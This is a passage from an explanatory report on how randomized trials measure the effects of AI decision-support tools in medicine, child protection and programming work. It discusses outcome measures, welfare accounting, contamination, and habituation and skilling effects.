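*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a non-randomized study, followed 2,906 patients whom an AI had flagged as being at high risk. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours and in 2.07% of the others. The AI had flagged everyone in both groups, so the study doesn't show how patients would have fared without it. Without random assignment, the difference may also have causes other than the quick response. Wards that respond quickly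 to alerts may be better staffed, and patients whose hearts stop soon after the alert have less time to be reassessed. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a published plan for a randomized trial of this kind of system.

### Trials that found fewer deaths, strokes or late cancers

Few trials of AI measure a serious health outcome. In 2024, Topol reported in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that none of the 88 earlier randomized trials of medical AI had deaths as its main outcome. Evidence for intensive care was still so thin that *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence* had to assume how many deaths an AI warning prevents, using a figure from studies of specialist staffing and remote monitoring.

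#### Warnings from a heart recording

In the Taiwanese trial that prompted Topol's remark, doctors received a warning if a patient's electrocardiogram suggested a high risk of death. Deaths within 90 days fell by about one for every 140 patients. Taj and colleagues report that the benefit was concentrated among patients with high-risk electrocardiograms, as expected if the warnings were responsible. In that group, the risk of death at any given time was 31% lower with the warnings (10% to 47%).

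*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, the trial's report, adds that these high-risk patients received more intensive care. Their death rate from heart disease fell from 2.4% to 0.2%. A warning is unlikely to prevent more than nine in ten cardiac deaths, and the wide confidence interval (a reduction of between 44% and 99%) suggests that the estimate depends on a handful of deaths. The researchers say they can't fully explain how the warnings saved lives. The overall reduction in deaths is more believable, although a second trial with a similar result would make it more so.

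#### Decision support after a stroke

*Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reports a trial with 21,603 stroke patients in China. The researchers randomly assigned 38 hospitals to use the system and 39 to provide their usual care. The system analysed brain scans, classified the cause of the stroke and recommended treatment. The main outcome was whether a patient had another stroke, had a heart attack or died from vascular disease within three months.

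One of these events happened to 2.9% of patients in hospitals with the system and 3.9% in the others (adjusted hazard ratio 0.74, interval 0.58 to 0.93). After a year, the figures were 4.0% and 5.5%. This is among the best evidence that decision support can improve patients' health, but the system did not significantly change disability or deaths from all causes. The composite counts a minor second stroke the same as a fatal one, so the 26% reduction may overstate how much patients' overall health improved.

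The improvement in care also seems puzzlingly small relative to the benefit. Hospitals with the system provided 91.4% of the recommended elements of care, compared with 89.8% in the others. With seven or eight elements per patient, that is about 12 extra elements for every 100 patients. Hospitals with the system also had one fewer vascular event per 100 patients, so each extra element would have to be remarkably effective to explain the whole benefit. The system may have improved care in ways this measure does not capture, for instance by helping doctors choose a better drug. According to BMJ Group's *Offers a more efficient and scalable method for improving stroke care*, doctors with the system also received training in using it, so the trial tested the software and the training together.

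#### Breast cancers that appear between screenings

In cancer screening, a better test finds more cancers straight away, but it may take many years to learn whether finding them saves lives. Researchers can get an earlier indication by counting interval cancers. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) define these as cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

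Their Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. As The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* explains, the AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read a scan, and also helped them detect cancers. The counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*:

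| Cancers found | Ordinary screening | Screening with AI |
|---|---|---|
| At screening | 262 | 338 |
| Between screenings | 93 | 82 |
| Between screenings, aggressive type | 59 | 43 |

The trial showed, as intended, that interval cancers were not meaningfully more common with AI. The evidence that they became rarer is weaker. A rough calculation from the counts gives a ratio of 0.88 for all interval cancers (interval 0.65 to 1.18) and 0.73 for aggressive ones (interval 0.49 to 1.08). Despite the headline, both intervals include 1, or no difference.

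Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers over the following two years, so most of the extra cancers would not have been diagnosed in that time without AI. Some may have become dangerous later, in which case finding them early could save lives, and others may never have caused any trouble. We can't tell from two years of follow-up how many were of each kind.

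A tool can also speed up a step that was not causing the delay. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, tested software in Britain that moved suspicious X-rays up the reading queue. The software did not significantly affect patients' progress towards a lung cancer diagnosis or treatment. Reading an X-ray sooner may do little good if the patient then waits just as long for a further scan.

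### Weighing the explanations for null results

A trial may have a null result because the advice is weak, clinicians ignore it, care was already good, or there were too few events to detect a benefit. These explanations call for different remedies, and the trials provide some evidence about which ones apply.

**Weak advice** as an explanation fits the Nigerian study best, since more than a third of the AI's recommendations moved the plan away from the physician's. It fits the Kenyan trial less well, because the panel approved of 92% of the advice in red alerts. But the panel's review of red alerts could not detect those the AI failed to raise, so the 92% figure may overstate how useful the assistant was.

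Ignored advice is a plausible explanation for the lack of a clear benefit in Kenya, where clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts reviewed. It can't be the main explanation in Nanjing, because the kidney alerts there greatly changed what clinicians did. In that trial, the recommended actions probably had little effect on the outcome.

**Good existing care** leaves less to improve. Penda Health already audited its clinicians' work and gave them feedback, and Agweyu and colleagues think this may have reduced the assistant's effect. But patients in the Chinese stroke hospitals still did better with decision support, even though the hospitals were already providing about 90% of recommended care. Care in Nigeria had plenty of room for improvement, since the treating physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans.

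The small number of events is certainly part of the explanation in Kenya. Only 31 of the patients in the analysis went to hospital or died, 14 with the AI and 17 without it. Detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. In Nanjing, 769 patients died within 28 days, so a large reduction in deaths would probably have shown up in the results.

Many patients in primary care also get better whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, one of the Kenyan trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's announcement. For other patients, the benefits of better treatment come much later. Two weeks is enough to see whether an infection clears up, but treating high blood pressure mainly prevents strokes and heart attacks years afterwards.

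Together, these explanations can leave a useful assistant with a very small effect. Suppose that treatment fails for 20 of every 1,000 patients, and that better decisions would have prevented 10 of those failures. The AI gives the right advice for 8 of the 10. If clinicians follow that advice one time in five, the AI prevents 1.6 failures, a reduction of 8%. If they always follow it, the AI prevents 8, or 40%. A trial as large as the Kenyan one would probably detect the larger reduction and almost certainly miss the smaller one.

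The positive trials suggest that AI is more likely to improve health when it addresses a specific danger, reaches high-risk patients and prompts effective action. This pattern comes from only a few trials, which differed in many other ways. The kidney alerts also addressed a specific danger in very ill patients but did not improve their health, so the first two conditions are not enough.

All of these trials compared care with a tool to care without it. None varied how the tool behaved or how hard it was to check, so researchers can suggest why a tool failed but can't test the explanation directly. The Kenya trial, for example, could have added a third arm in which clinicians had to give a reason before dismissing a red alert. If those clinicians followed more of the good advice and fewer of their patients failed treatment, it would be much more convincing that the tool had failed because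 its advice was ignored. Making alerts more persuasive would be the wrong fix if patients did no better even when clinicians followed the advice.

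## Output and welfare outcomes: public services, work and total benefit

Hospital records can also help evaluate decisions made outside hospitals. When someone in the United States reports suspected child abuse or neglect, social workers have to decide, often within minutes, whether to send an investigator. They can't visit every family, and a child in a family they pass over may arrive injured in an emergency room months later.

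### Risk scores in child protection

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) used such records in a trial in a large Colorado county. Teams of about six social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports, and sent an investigator in about 30% of cases. For randomly chosen households, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child, which predicted whether the agency would remove the child from home within two years. A statistical model calculated the score from the family's history with the agency, not from the new allegation, which the team had to judge for itself. The trial ran for 17 months and included 4,681 children.

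Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it, but they did not investigate more of the children with high scores, and the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. There is still encouraging, but not overwhelming, evidence that the score benefited children. Those in the arm with the score had 21% fewer later hospital visits for injuries (0.034 fewer per child, compared with an average of 0.166 in the other arm). The p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect, was 0.068, which implies a 95% interval from a fall of about 42% to a rise of 1 or 2%. An index that combines five kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).

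The January 2025 version of the paper reports a larger fall in injuries, 29%, mainly because it counts hospital visits only for the 3,431 children referred in the trial's first year. The February 2026 version includes all the children. There is a case for the narrower sample, because the hospital data end three months after the trial and teams could see every child's score in those months, so children who joined late add little information about outcomes without the score. But the trial was registered in the AEA RCT Registry before it began, and Grimon and Mills acknowledge that their original plan did not include this restriction. Restrictions added later can exaggerate an effect even when the reasons for them are good, so the February 2026 figure of 21% is safer.

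The score seems to have helped teams choose better whom to investigate, even though they did not follow it. Among children they decided not to investigate, those in the arm with the score later came to slightly less harm (0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance). Among children they did investigate, investigators found an injury in about 11% of cases with the score and 6% without it. Teams with the score also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes a little more often in their notes. Perhaps the score saved them from piecing together the family's history and left more attention for the new allegation. Grimon and Mills can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded teams to consider the history, because no arm received an uninformative score.

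Following the score more closely would probably have gained little. Among children with the highest score, 20, whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score and only 0.1 above when they could. So teams that saw a 20 and still did not investigate usually had a good reason.

A second trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. In this trial, access to a risk score did change decisions, leading to more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk and little change for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

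The changes were concentrated among the highest-risk children. This fits the findings of *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026), which used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. Even when a score was extreme, they seldom changed a decision to match it, often because they thought it gave too much weight to old events. The supervisors in Northampton County may have been more willing to act on a high score, or may have had more services to offer.

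### Records as a source of outcomes

The Colorado model has an accuracy score of 0.76, meaning that between a randomly chosen child whom the agency later removed and one whom it did not, the removed child has the higher risk score about 76% of the time. That is fairly good, but the model predicts the agency's own decisions, so the researchers needed records of what happened to the children to learn whether showing teams the score prevented injuries.

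The hospital records came from outside the agency, and the model's developers had no access to them. Grimon and Mills matched children to visits across the state by name, birth date and gender, so they could still track families who moved to another county. Using hospital records also meant they did not have to rely on parents to report hurting their children.

Records include only the problems somebody noticed, and a tool can change how often people notice them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 children suffer an injury in the comparison arm and 80 of 1,000 in the arm with a risk score. Professionals notice half the injuries in the comparison arm and 70% in the risk-score arm, because the score leads them to visit more of the families in danger. The records will then show 50 injuries without the score and 56 with it, an apparent increase of 12%, even though the tool prevented a fifth of the injuries.

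The injuries that Colorado's investigators found rose from 6% to 11%, but these injuries dated from before the investigators' visits. The rise is therefore better read as a sign that investigators were visiting the right families than as evidence that the score had endangered children. An investigation can also lead to more hospital visits, for instance if the investigator notices an untreated illness. Grimon and Mills therefore left out hospital visits in the first 30 days after each report, and found similar results when they left out the first 60.

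The error could also run in the opposite direction if parents who fear another report stop taking their children to hospital. To check this, the researchers looked at visits for cancer and COVID, which maltreatment should not affect, and found no change. This is only partly reassuring, because a parent might seek treatment for a child's cancer but not for an injury that could prompt another report.

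Later reports to the agency, the outcome that improved in Northampton County, are more vulnerable to this problem. Families who receive services meet more professionals who must by law report their suspicions, which could raise the number of reports. Foster care could lower it, because neighbours and teachers have less to report about parents whose child no longer lives with them. The score increased foster placements, so this may explain some of the fall in reports. That would still mean that some children were out of danger at home, but not necessarily that they were better off in foster care. In Colorado, new reports fell by about 5%, which was not statistically significant.

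### Measured time and felt time

Few workplaces keep records like a hospital's, so studies of AI at work often count output. For programmers, that might be lines of code or the number of changes they submit. Both can rise without more work getting done, since AI may write longer code for the same purpose and programmers may split one change into several.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by fixing the tasks in advance. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Researchers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, then randomly decided for each of 246 tasks whether the programmers could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when they could, although the programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24% and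 afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

The programmers also reported the measured times themselves, but they did so task by task, with screen recordings as a check. Their overall impression therefore contradicted their own logs by about 39 percentage points. They were also free not to use the AI, and some may have accepted a slower method because it took less effort, which would be a benefit that completion times don't measure. But they also thought they were faster, so misjudgement must be a large part of the explanation.

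The slowdown applies to tools from the first half of 2025 and is a poor guide to current ones. METR (2026) began a second experiment that August, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones:

| Programmers | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of them, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

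METR considers the later results unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged participation. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial was therefore missing many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. Some participants also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken. Any trial with an arm that forbids AI may have these problems once people rely on it.

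Even an accurate measure of time can overstate the benefit of AI when people use it for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher spends one hour using AI to make a chart that would have taken ten hours by hand, and that they would not have made without AI. Comparing the two times gives a saving of nine hours, but if the chart is worth only half an hour of the researcher's normal work, making it wasted half an hour.

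METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in the year, and the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimate of how much AI increased the value of their work was lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Few of the people METR contacted by email replied, and METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured time, reported smaller gains than any other group. The ratio between the two estimates is probably more informative than either estimate alone.

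### Welfare as a sum

Faster work is good only if it leaves somebody better off. To find out whether a tool does more good than harm overall, researchers can add up its effects:

change in welfare = value of changed outcomes − value of extra user time − value of extra checking time − extra tool cost

Each term is a difference between two arms. If a tool saves time, the extra time is negative and counts as a benefit. Checking has its own term because a tool can speed up the task but add to the time spent verifying it. Each minute should be counted only once. The tool's cost includes training and maintenance as well as running the model. Researchers should also state who gains and who loses, since a positive total may include a large loss for one group.

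The outcomes in other trials cover only parts of this sum. Earnings per minute in Merali's experiments, for example, leave out effects on the client, and the profits of Kenyan entrepreneurs leave out effects on their customers and competitors. The well-being score in the British advice trial is broader but covers only the person who received the advice. The antibiotic savings in Kenya are also a small part of the sum.

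In this invented example, use and satisfaction rise while welfare falls. A housing association's staff use an AI assistant to decide which repair requests are urgent. The association randomly assigns requests to the old assistant or to a new one, which writes more fluent and confident recommendations. Staff use the old assistant for 40% of the requests assigned to it and the new one for 70%, and their satisfaction rises from 3.6 to 4.3 out of 5. But for every 1,000 requests, staff wrongly delay 28 urgent repairs with the new assistant, compared with 20 with the old one. Each delay causes an average of $500 of damage to a tenant's belongings.

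| Effect of the new assistant, per 1,000 requests | Value | Who gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 fewer hours handling requests, at $30 an hour | +$3,000 | Association |
| 20 more hours checking advice, at $30 an hour | −$600 | Association |
| Tool costs $0.50 more per request | −$500 | Association |
| Eight more urgent repairs delayed, at $500 each | −$4,000 | Tenants |
| Total | −$2,100 | |

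The association gains $1,900 and the tenants lose $4,000. A manager who looked only at the association's budget, or at how much the staff liked the tool, would choose the new assistant. Staff satisfaction is also part of welfare, and the table omits it, but it would have to be worth more than $2.10 per request to reverse the result.

A sum like this is only as precise as its least certain large item. With 1,000 requests in each arm, the 95% interval for delayed repairs would run from about 5 fewer to 21 more. Even if everything else were known exactly, the total could range from a gain of about $4,600 to a loss of about $8,800. The association would need several thousand requests in each arm to be fairly confident of detecting the increase in delays, but far fewer to detect the saving in staff time.

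Grimon and Mills did a similar calculation with real data. They estimate that the score kept about 20 children out of the worst-affected 1%, and treat each as a case of maltreatment prevented. At $62,500 per child in public spending, such as on health care and special education, that saves $1.25 million. The tool cost about $280,000 over two years and discussions took no longer with it, so preventing five cases would cover the cost.

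The weakest part of the calculation is the assumed saving from keeping a child out of that group. Many of the children had probably suffered maltreatment already, so preventing further harm might save much less than $62,500. If it saved only a quarter as much, the tool would have to help 18 children to cover its cost. That is close to the estimate of 20, which is based on a worst-affected group of only about 34. The calculation also counts only public money, so it leaves out the benefit to the children themselves.

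The total leaves out how the benefits were shared. Teams investigated Black children much more often than others when they did not have the score, but with it they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children. Grimon and Mills could not detect any resulting increase in harm. Families who avoided a needless investigation benefited, though only about 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black.

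### The objection to putting a price on outcomes

Many people will object that there is no correct price for a child's injury, and that a welfare sum presents a moral choice as arithmetic. The Colorado calculation gives them some support. Grimon and Mills also cite a lifetime cost of $250,000 per maltreated child. Using that figure raises the total for the same 20 children from $1.25 million to $5 million, entirely because it counts losses to the children as well as to the public.

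Prices based on what people would pay can also misstate the value of a benefit. Poor tenants might pay less than rich ones to avoid the same flood because they have less money, not because they mind it less. METR's respondents said they would give up a median of 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but METR regards this as weak evidence of the tools' value, partly because much of the benefit from an employee's work goes to the employer.

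Leaving out prices still sets the relative value of the outcomes, just as counting all errors equally still sets a loss ratio. If the housing association made staff time its primary outcome, the new assistant would win, but the damage to tenants would be given no value. Choosing delayed repairs would favour the old assistant and ignore staff time. Composite outcomes, such as treatment failure in the Kenyan clinic trial, also set relative values through the weight they give to each kind of event.

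The weights in an index of outcomes can be hard to see. Grimon and Mills divided each of five measures of harm by its standard deviation and averaged the results, which gives rare events more weight. Judging by the standard errors in the 2025 version, one hospital visit with a diagnosis of maltreatment raises its component of the index roughly 13 times as much as one emergency or other high-priority visit raises its component. That ratio may be sensible, but it comes from how much the two measures vary among these children, not from a judgment about how much worse maltreatment is.

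This reply is sound, but it doesn't justify reporting only the total. Readers who value the outcomes differently can't easily draw their own conclusions from a single figure. Researchers can publish each item in the total and, as with the loss ratio, report the price at which the answer would change. For the housing association, that price is about $240 per delayed repair. Tenants and managers might well agree that a flooded kitchen costs more than that, even if they never agree on an exact figure.

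## Whom to randomize, and what repeated use does to the answer

The housing association randomly assigned each repair request to the old or new assistant, so the same staff worked with both. This is a cheap way to run a trial, but someone who has spent the morning with the new assistant may carry habits they picked up from using it into requests handled with the old one. The two arms would then differ less than two offices that each had only one assistant.

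Researchers can randomize single cases, decision-makers, whole teams or sites, or periods of time, for instance by switching a tool on and off in alternate weeks. The table shows roughly how many patients a trial needs for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 10% to 8%.

| What chance assigns | What can go wrong | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single cases | Users carry habits from assisted to unassisted cases | 6,400 |
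| Weeks | Users carry habits from one week to the next | 8,000 |
| Decision-makers | Colleagues share patients and advice | 12,800 |
| Clinics | With few clinics, the arms may differ by luck | 42,000 |

The numbers rise because patients who share a clinician, clinic or week tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information. (The table assumes ten clinicians per clinic, each with 100 patients over 20 weeks. The assumed correlation is 0.01 between patients of the same clinician and 0.005 between other patients of the same clinic, with an extra 0.005 within a week.)

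Software sometimes limits whom a trial can randomize. The guide *Cluster‐Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* notes that hospitals usually launch decision support by updating the whole record system. *Improving Musculoskeletal Care Quality With a Web-Based Clinical Decision Support System* reports a trial that randomized 19 British general practices, because any clinician in a practice could open the tool once it was installed. The record system in the Kenyan trial could show the assistant to some clinicians and hide it from others, so Agweyu and colleagues could randomize clinicians.

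Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials published between January 2023 and June 2026. Of these, 189 randomized decision-makers, 52 randomized single decisions and 11 randomized groups of decision-makers. Nearly all the rest had people do each task without AI and then with it. Every trial had people who used the AI more than once, but only 51 examined whether its effect changed with use or persisted afterwards. The count of 51 may not be exact, because an AI tool did the search and first reading, and Wang corrected its classification of 36 trials on this point.

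### How one clinician contaminates a trial

Suppose a clinician needlessly prescribes antibiotics to 30 of every 100 children with colds. In a trial, a computer tosses a coin for each child to decide whether to show her the AI's advice. With the advice, she prescribes needlessly to 10 in 100. After a few weeks she has learned which prescriptions the AI advises against, and her rate without the advice falls to 15 in 100. The trial now shows a benefit of 5 points, although her rate with the advice is 20 points lower than before the trial. This effect of the advice on children in the control arm is called contamination. It can also hide harm, because if she stops examining ears when the AI never mentions them, children in both arms get worse care and the trial shows no difference.

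Clinicians do seem to learn in this way. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier rollout of the Kenyan assistant, in which a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics received it while it ran silently for the others. Among clinicians with the assistant, the share of visits in which its first check gave a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in under three months. Among the others, it stayed at 45–50%. If the clinics had randomized visits instead, clinicians would probably have applied what they learned in their unassisted visits too.

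Clinicians with the assistant may have learned partly from their managers, who coached them and showed them how they ranked against their peers. They may also have learned to write notes that avoid a red alert without changing how they treated patients.

The trial by Agweyu and colleagues began in the same network four days after this rollout ended. Penda's clinicians had also had access to an older version of the assistant since early 2024 and used it in about 60% of visits. So although the comparison arm had no AI during the trial, many of its clinicians had probably learned from AI before. If those lessons lasted, the trial would understate the difference between having the assistant and never having had it.

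Researchers can measure contamination by randomizing twice. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that did this at a hospital in Sichuan, China, with a chatbot that patients could consult before seeing a physician. The researchers randomly chose 117 of 179 physicians, then offered the chatbot for a random half of those physicians' online appointments. Offering it cut the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points. To check for contamination, the researchers compared the chosen physicians' patients who weren't offered the chatbot with patients of the other 62 physicians, and found no significant differences in care.

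This is only mildly reassuring about contamination in general. Patients used the chatbot in 17% of the visits for which it was available, so it preceded fewer than one in ten of the chosen physicians' visits in the trial. The physicians also never used the AI themselves, and a doctor who reads its advice all day has much more opportunity to learn from it.

Even if the advice has no effect on the unassisted cases, people may treat it differently when they see it only some of the time. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models three ways this could happen. People may pay more attention to advice they see often, run out of capacity to act on warnings, or lose trust as they see more mistakes.

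Suppose a judge ignores a risk score until it appears in more than 60% of cases. A trial that showed it in half of them would find no effect, even if the judge would follow the score once the court used it in every case. Limited capacity can bias the result the other way. If a team can make ten extra visits a week and a trial shows it ten of 20 warnings, the team can act on every warning it sees, but it could act on only half if it saw all 20.

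In the Dane County trial, a single judge saw the score in alternate cases, so seeing it in one case could have affected the judge's decisions in later ones. Imai and colleagues tested for this effect and found no sign of it, but they acknowledge that the test may have been too weak to detect it.

### Four effects of one tool

Wang and Baiocchi separate what a tool does on first use from what it does after long use. Let Y(earlier, now) be the average outcome in a given week, where 1 means that the decision-maker has AI and 0 means no AI. Here are some invented results for week 12:

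| Earlier weeks | Week 12 | Patients who recover |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | No AI | Y(0,0) = 80% |
| No AI | AI | Y(0,1) = 86% |
| AI | AI | Y(1,1) = 77% |
| AI | No AI | Y(1,0) = 74% |

Comparing these rows gives four estimands:

- Immediate effect: Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) = +6 points. This is the effect of using the AI for the first time.
- Habituation effect: Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) = −9 points. This is the difference that earlier use makes to people who have the AI now.
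- Global effect: Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = −3 points. This compares always having the AI with never having it, and equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect.
- Skilling effect: Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) = −6 points. A negative figure means a loss of skill.

A one-day trial would show a benefit of 6 points, but a hospital that adopted the tool on that evidence would be harming its patients by week 12. Switching the tool off for a day at that point would not reveal the mistake. Recovery would fall from 77% to 74%, so the tool would seem to help by 3 points, but only because its users had become worse at working without it. Trattner calls this kind of difference the tool-removal cost, and stresses that it measures what the tool contributes now, which is separate from any loss of skill.

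These effects also help explain why the tool's effect changes over time. Suppose it was +8 points in week 1, when nobody had used the tool before. By week 12, the global effect is 11 points lower. Habituation accounts for 9 of those points. The other 2 come from the immediate effect falling from +8 to +6, perhaps because even clinicians without the tool gained experience, or because different patients arrived.

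If a tool does harm at first but helps after practice, Wang and Baiocchi suggest realistic training before people use it on actual cases. If it helps at first but the benefit fades, users may be trusting it too much or ignoring it. The four numbers do not show which, so the researchers recommend follow-up interviews. Recording how often users follow good and bad advice would also help.

### Starting late and stopping early

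To estimate all four effects, a trial needs some people who have just started using the AI and some who have just stopped. Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design, in which some users start late, others stop early, and the rest have the AI always or never. This is a small version with three periods:

| User | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | AI | AI | AI |
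| B | AI | AI | No AI |
| C | AI | No AI | No AI |
| D | No AI | AI | AI |
| E | No AI | No AI | AI |
| F | No AI | No AI | No AI |

In a real trial, each letter would stand for a group of people, and chance would decide who joins which group. Each effect then comes from a simple difference in average outcomes:

| Effect | In period 2 | In period 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | D minus E and F | E minus F |
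| Habituation | A and B minus D | A minus E |
| Global | A and B minus E and F | A minus F |
| Skilling | C minus E and F | B minus F |

B counts as a constant user in period 2, because stopping later cannot affect what B does in that period. By period 3, C and D have mixed histories, so all four comparisons exclude them. Wang and Baiocchi derive the group sizes that minimize the worst-case error across all the effects. For 100 users and three periods, their formula gives about 19 people who always have the AI, 22 who never do, 34 who start late and 25 who stop early. The estimate of the global effect in period 3 then uses only the 41 people who always or never have the AI. Its confidence interval is about 1.6 times as wide as in a trial where 50 people always have the AI and 50 never do.

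That simpler trial is better for researchers who want only the global effect. After the first period, however, it cannot separate the immediate effect from habituation, and it provides no data on how people work once they lose the tool.

### What goes wrong when chance assigns each case

Randomizing single cases also takes fewer resources than the double wedge, but it can give a biased estimate of the global effect. Wang and Baiocchi work out the bias for three ways in which users might change. In the formulas, p is the share of cases with AI, μ is the share of its recommendations that are right, and β is the strength of the change. The example uses p = 50%, μ = 80% and β = 20 points.

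| How users change | Long-run bias | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Growing over-reliance: they agree with the AI more as they use it | −(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β | −6 points |
| Alert fatigue: they agree less as they see more mistakes | +(1 − p)(2μ − 1)(1 − μ)β | +1.2 points |
| Gradual calibration: they agree more when it is right and less when it is wrong | −(1 − p)β | −10 points |

If people always had the AI, their agreement with it would eventually rise by 20 points, but in the trial they have it for only half their cases, so agreement rises by 10. The AI's answer is right 80% of the time and, because the decision is yes-or-no, the opposite answer is right the other 20%. Each extra point of agreement therefore adds 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points of accuracy. Because of the 10-point shortfall in agreement, the trial understates the benefit by 10 × 0.6 = 6 points, which gives the −6 points.

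Growing over-reliance improves decisions in this model because its users are equally likely to agree with right and wrong advice, so agreeing more often helps whenever the AI is right more than half the time. Real users who can spot many of the AI's mistakes could lose that ability as they come to rely on its advice, and the trial might then overstate the benefit. All three cases also assume that using the AI does not change unassisted work. If it does, this contamination would add a further bias.

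A biased estimate can still be closer to the truth than an unbiased but very noisy one. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations, the double wedge had the smaller typical error for the average global effect only above these numbers of decision-makers:

| Strength of the change | Growing over-reliance | Alert fatigue | Gradual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3,678 | No size tested | 1,247 |
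| 10 points | 833 | No size tested | 260 |
| 20 points | 175 | 5,827 | Every size tested |

The median trial in their review had 89 decision-makers, so most would be too small for the double wedge to be worthwhile unless users changed a lot. Alert fatigue causes so little bias here that randomizing cases is usually the better way to estimate the global effect. But a trial that randomizes cases can't straightforwardly estimate the other three effects without further assumptions.

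### Where chatbots break the assumptions

The double wedge relies on several assumptions that suit a simple alert better than a chatbot.

The algorithm should stay fixed, so that someone who starts in period 3 gets the same tool as someone who started in period 1. But companies update language models, and a chatbot that remembers its user also changes with use. The habituation effect would then combine what the user has learned about the AI with what the AI has stored about the user. Researchers could freeze the version and clear the memory, but they would then be testing a different product from the one people use.

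The effect of repeated use can be hard to isolate when the tool also changes, as it did in the Kenyan rollout. Clinicians with the assistant made 4% fewer treatment errors than those without it in the first month, and 13% fewer in the main period that followed. Practice could explain the improvement, but Penda also made the software faster, adjusted its alerts and began coaching clinicians. Both estimates are also imprecise enough that much of the difference between them could be due to chance.

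An alert gives every user the same advice about the same patient, and researchers can record that advice even when they hide it from the user. A chatbot's advice depends on what the user asks, so experienced users may get better answers by asking better questions. Researchers also can't record the advice that a user without the chatbot would have received, because nobody can know what that user would have asked.

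A chatbot that talks to patients can affect them directly, as well as through the physician's decision. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, 84.5% of patients who had been offered the chatbot intended to follow their physician's advice fully, compared with about 90% of the others. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and hospital records showed no difference in whether patients bought their medicines or completed their tests. Still, two patients with the same prescription could fare differently if one remembered a chatbot's warning.

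The design also assumes that decision-makers do not affect one another. If a tool leads one doctor to send more patients to intensive care, there may be no beds left for a colleague's patients. Wang and Baiocchi suggest giving all decision-makers at a site the same schedule, which further raises the number of patients needed.

### Does using AI erode skill?

The most discussed evidence of lost skill is observational. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four centres introduced an AI detector. Sánchez reports that the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into bowel cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after (interval for the change, −10.5 to −1.6 percentage points). That interval is probably too narrow, because it seems to ignore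 differences between doctors.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes the published objections. The two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall significantly. The study is a good reason to run a trial, but it does not establish that AI caused the decline.

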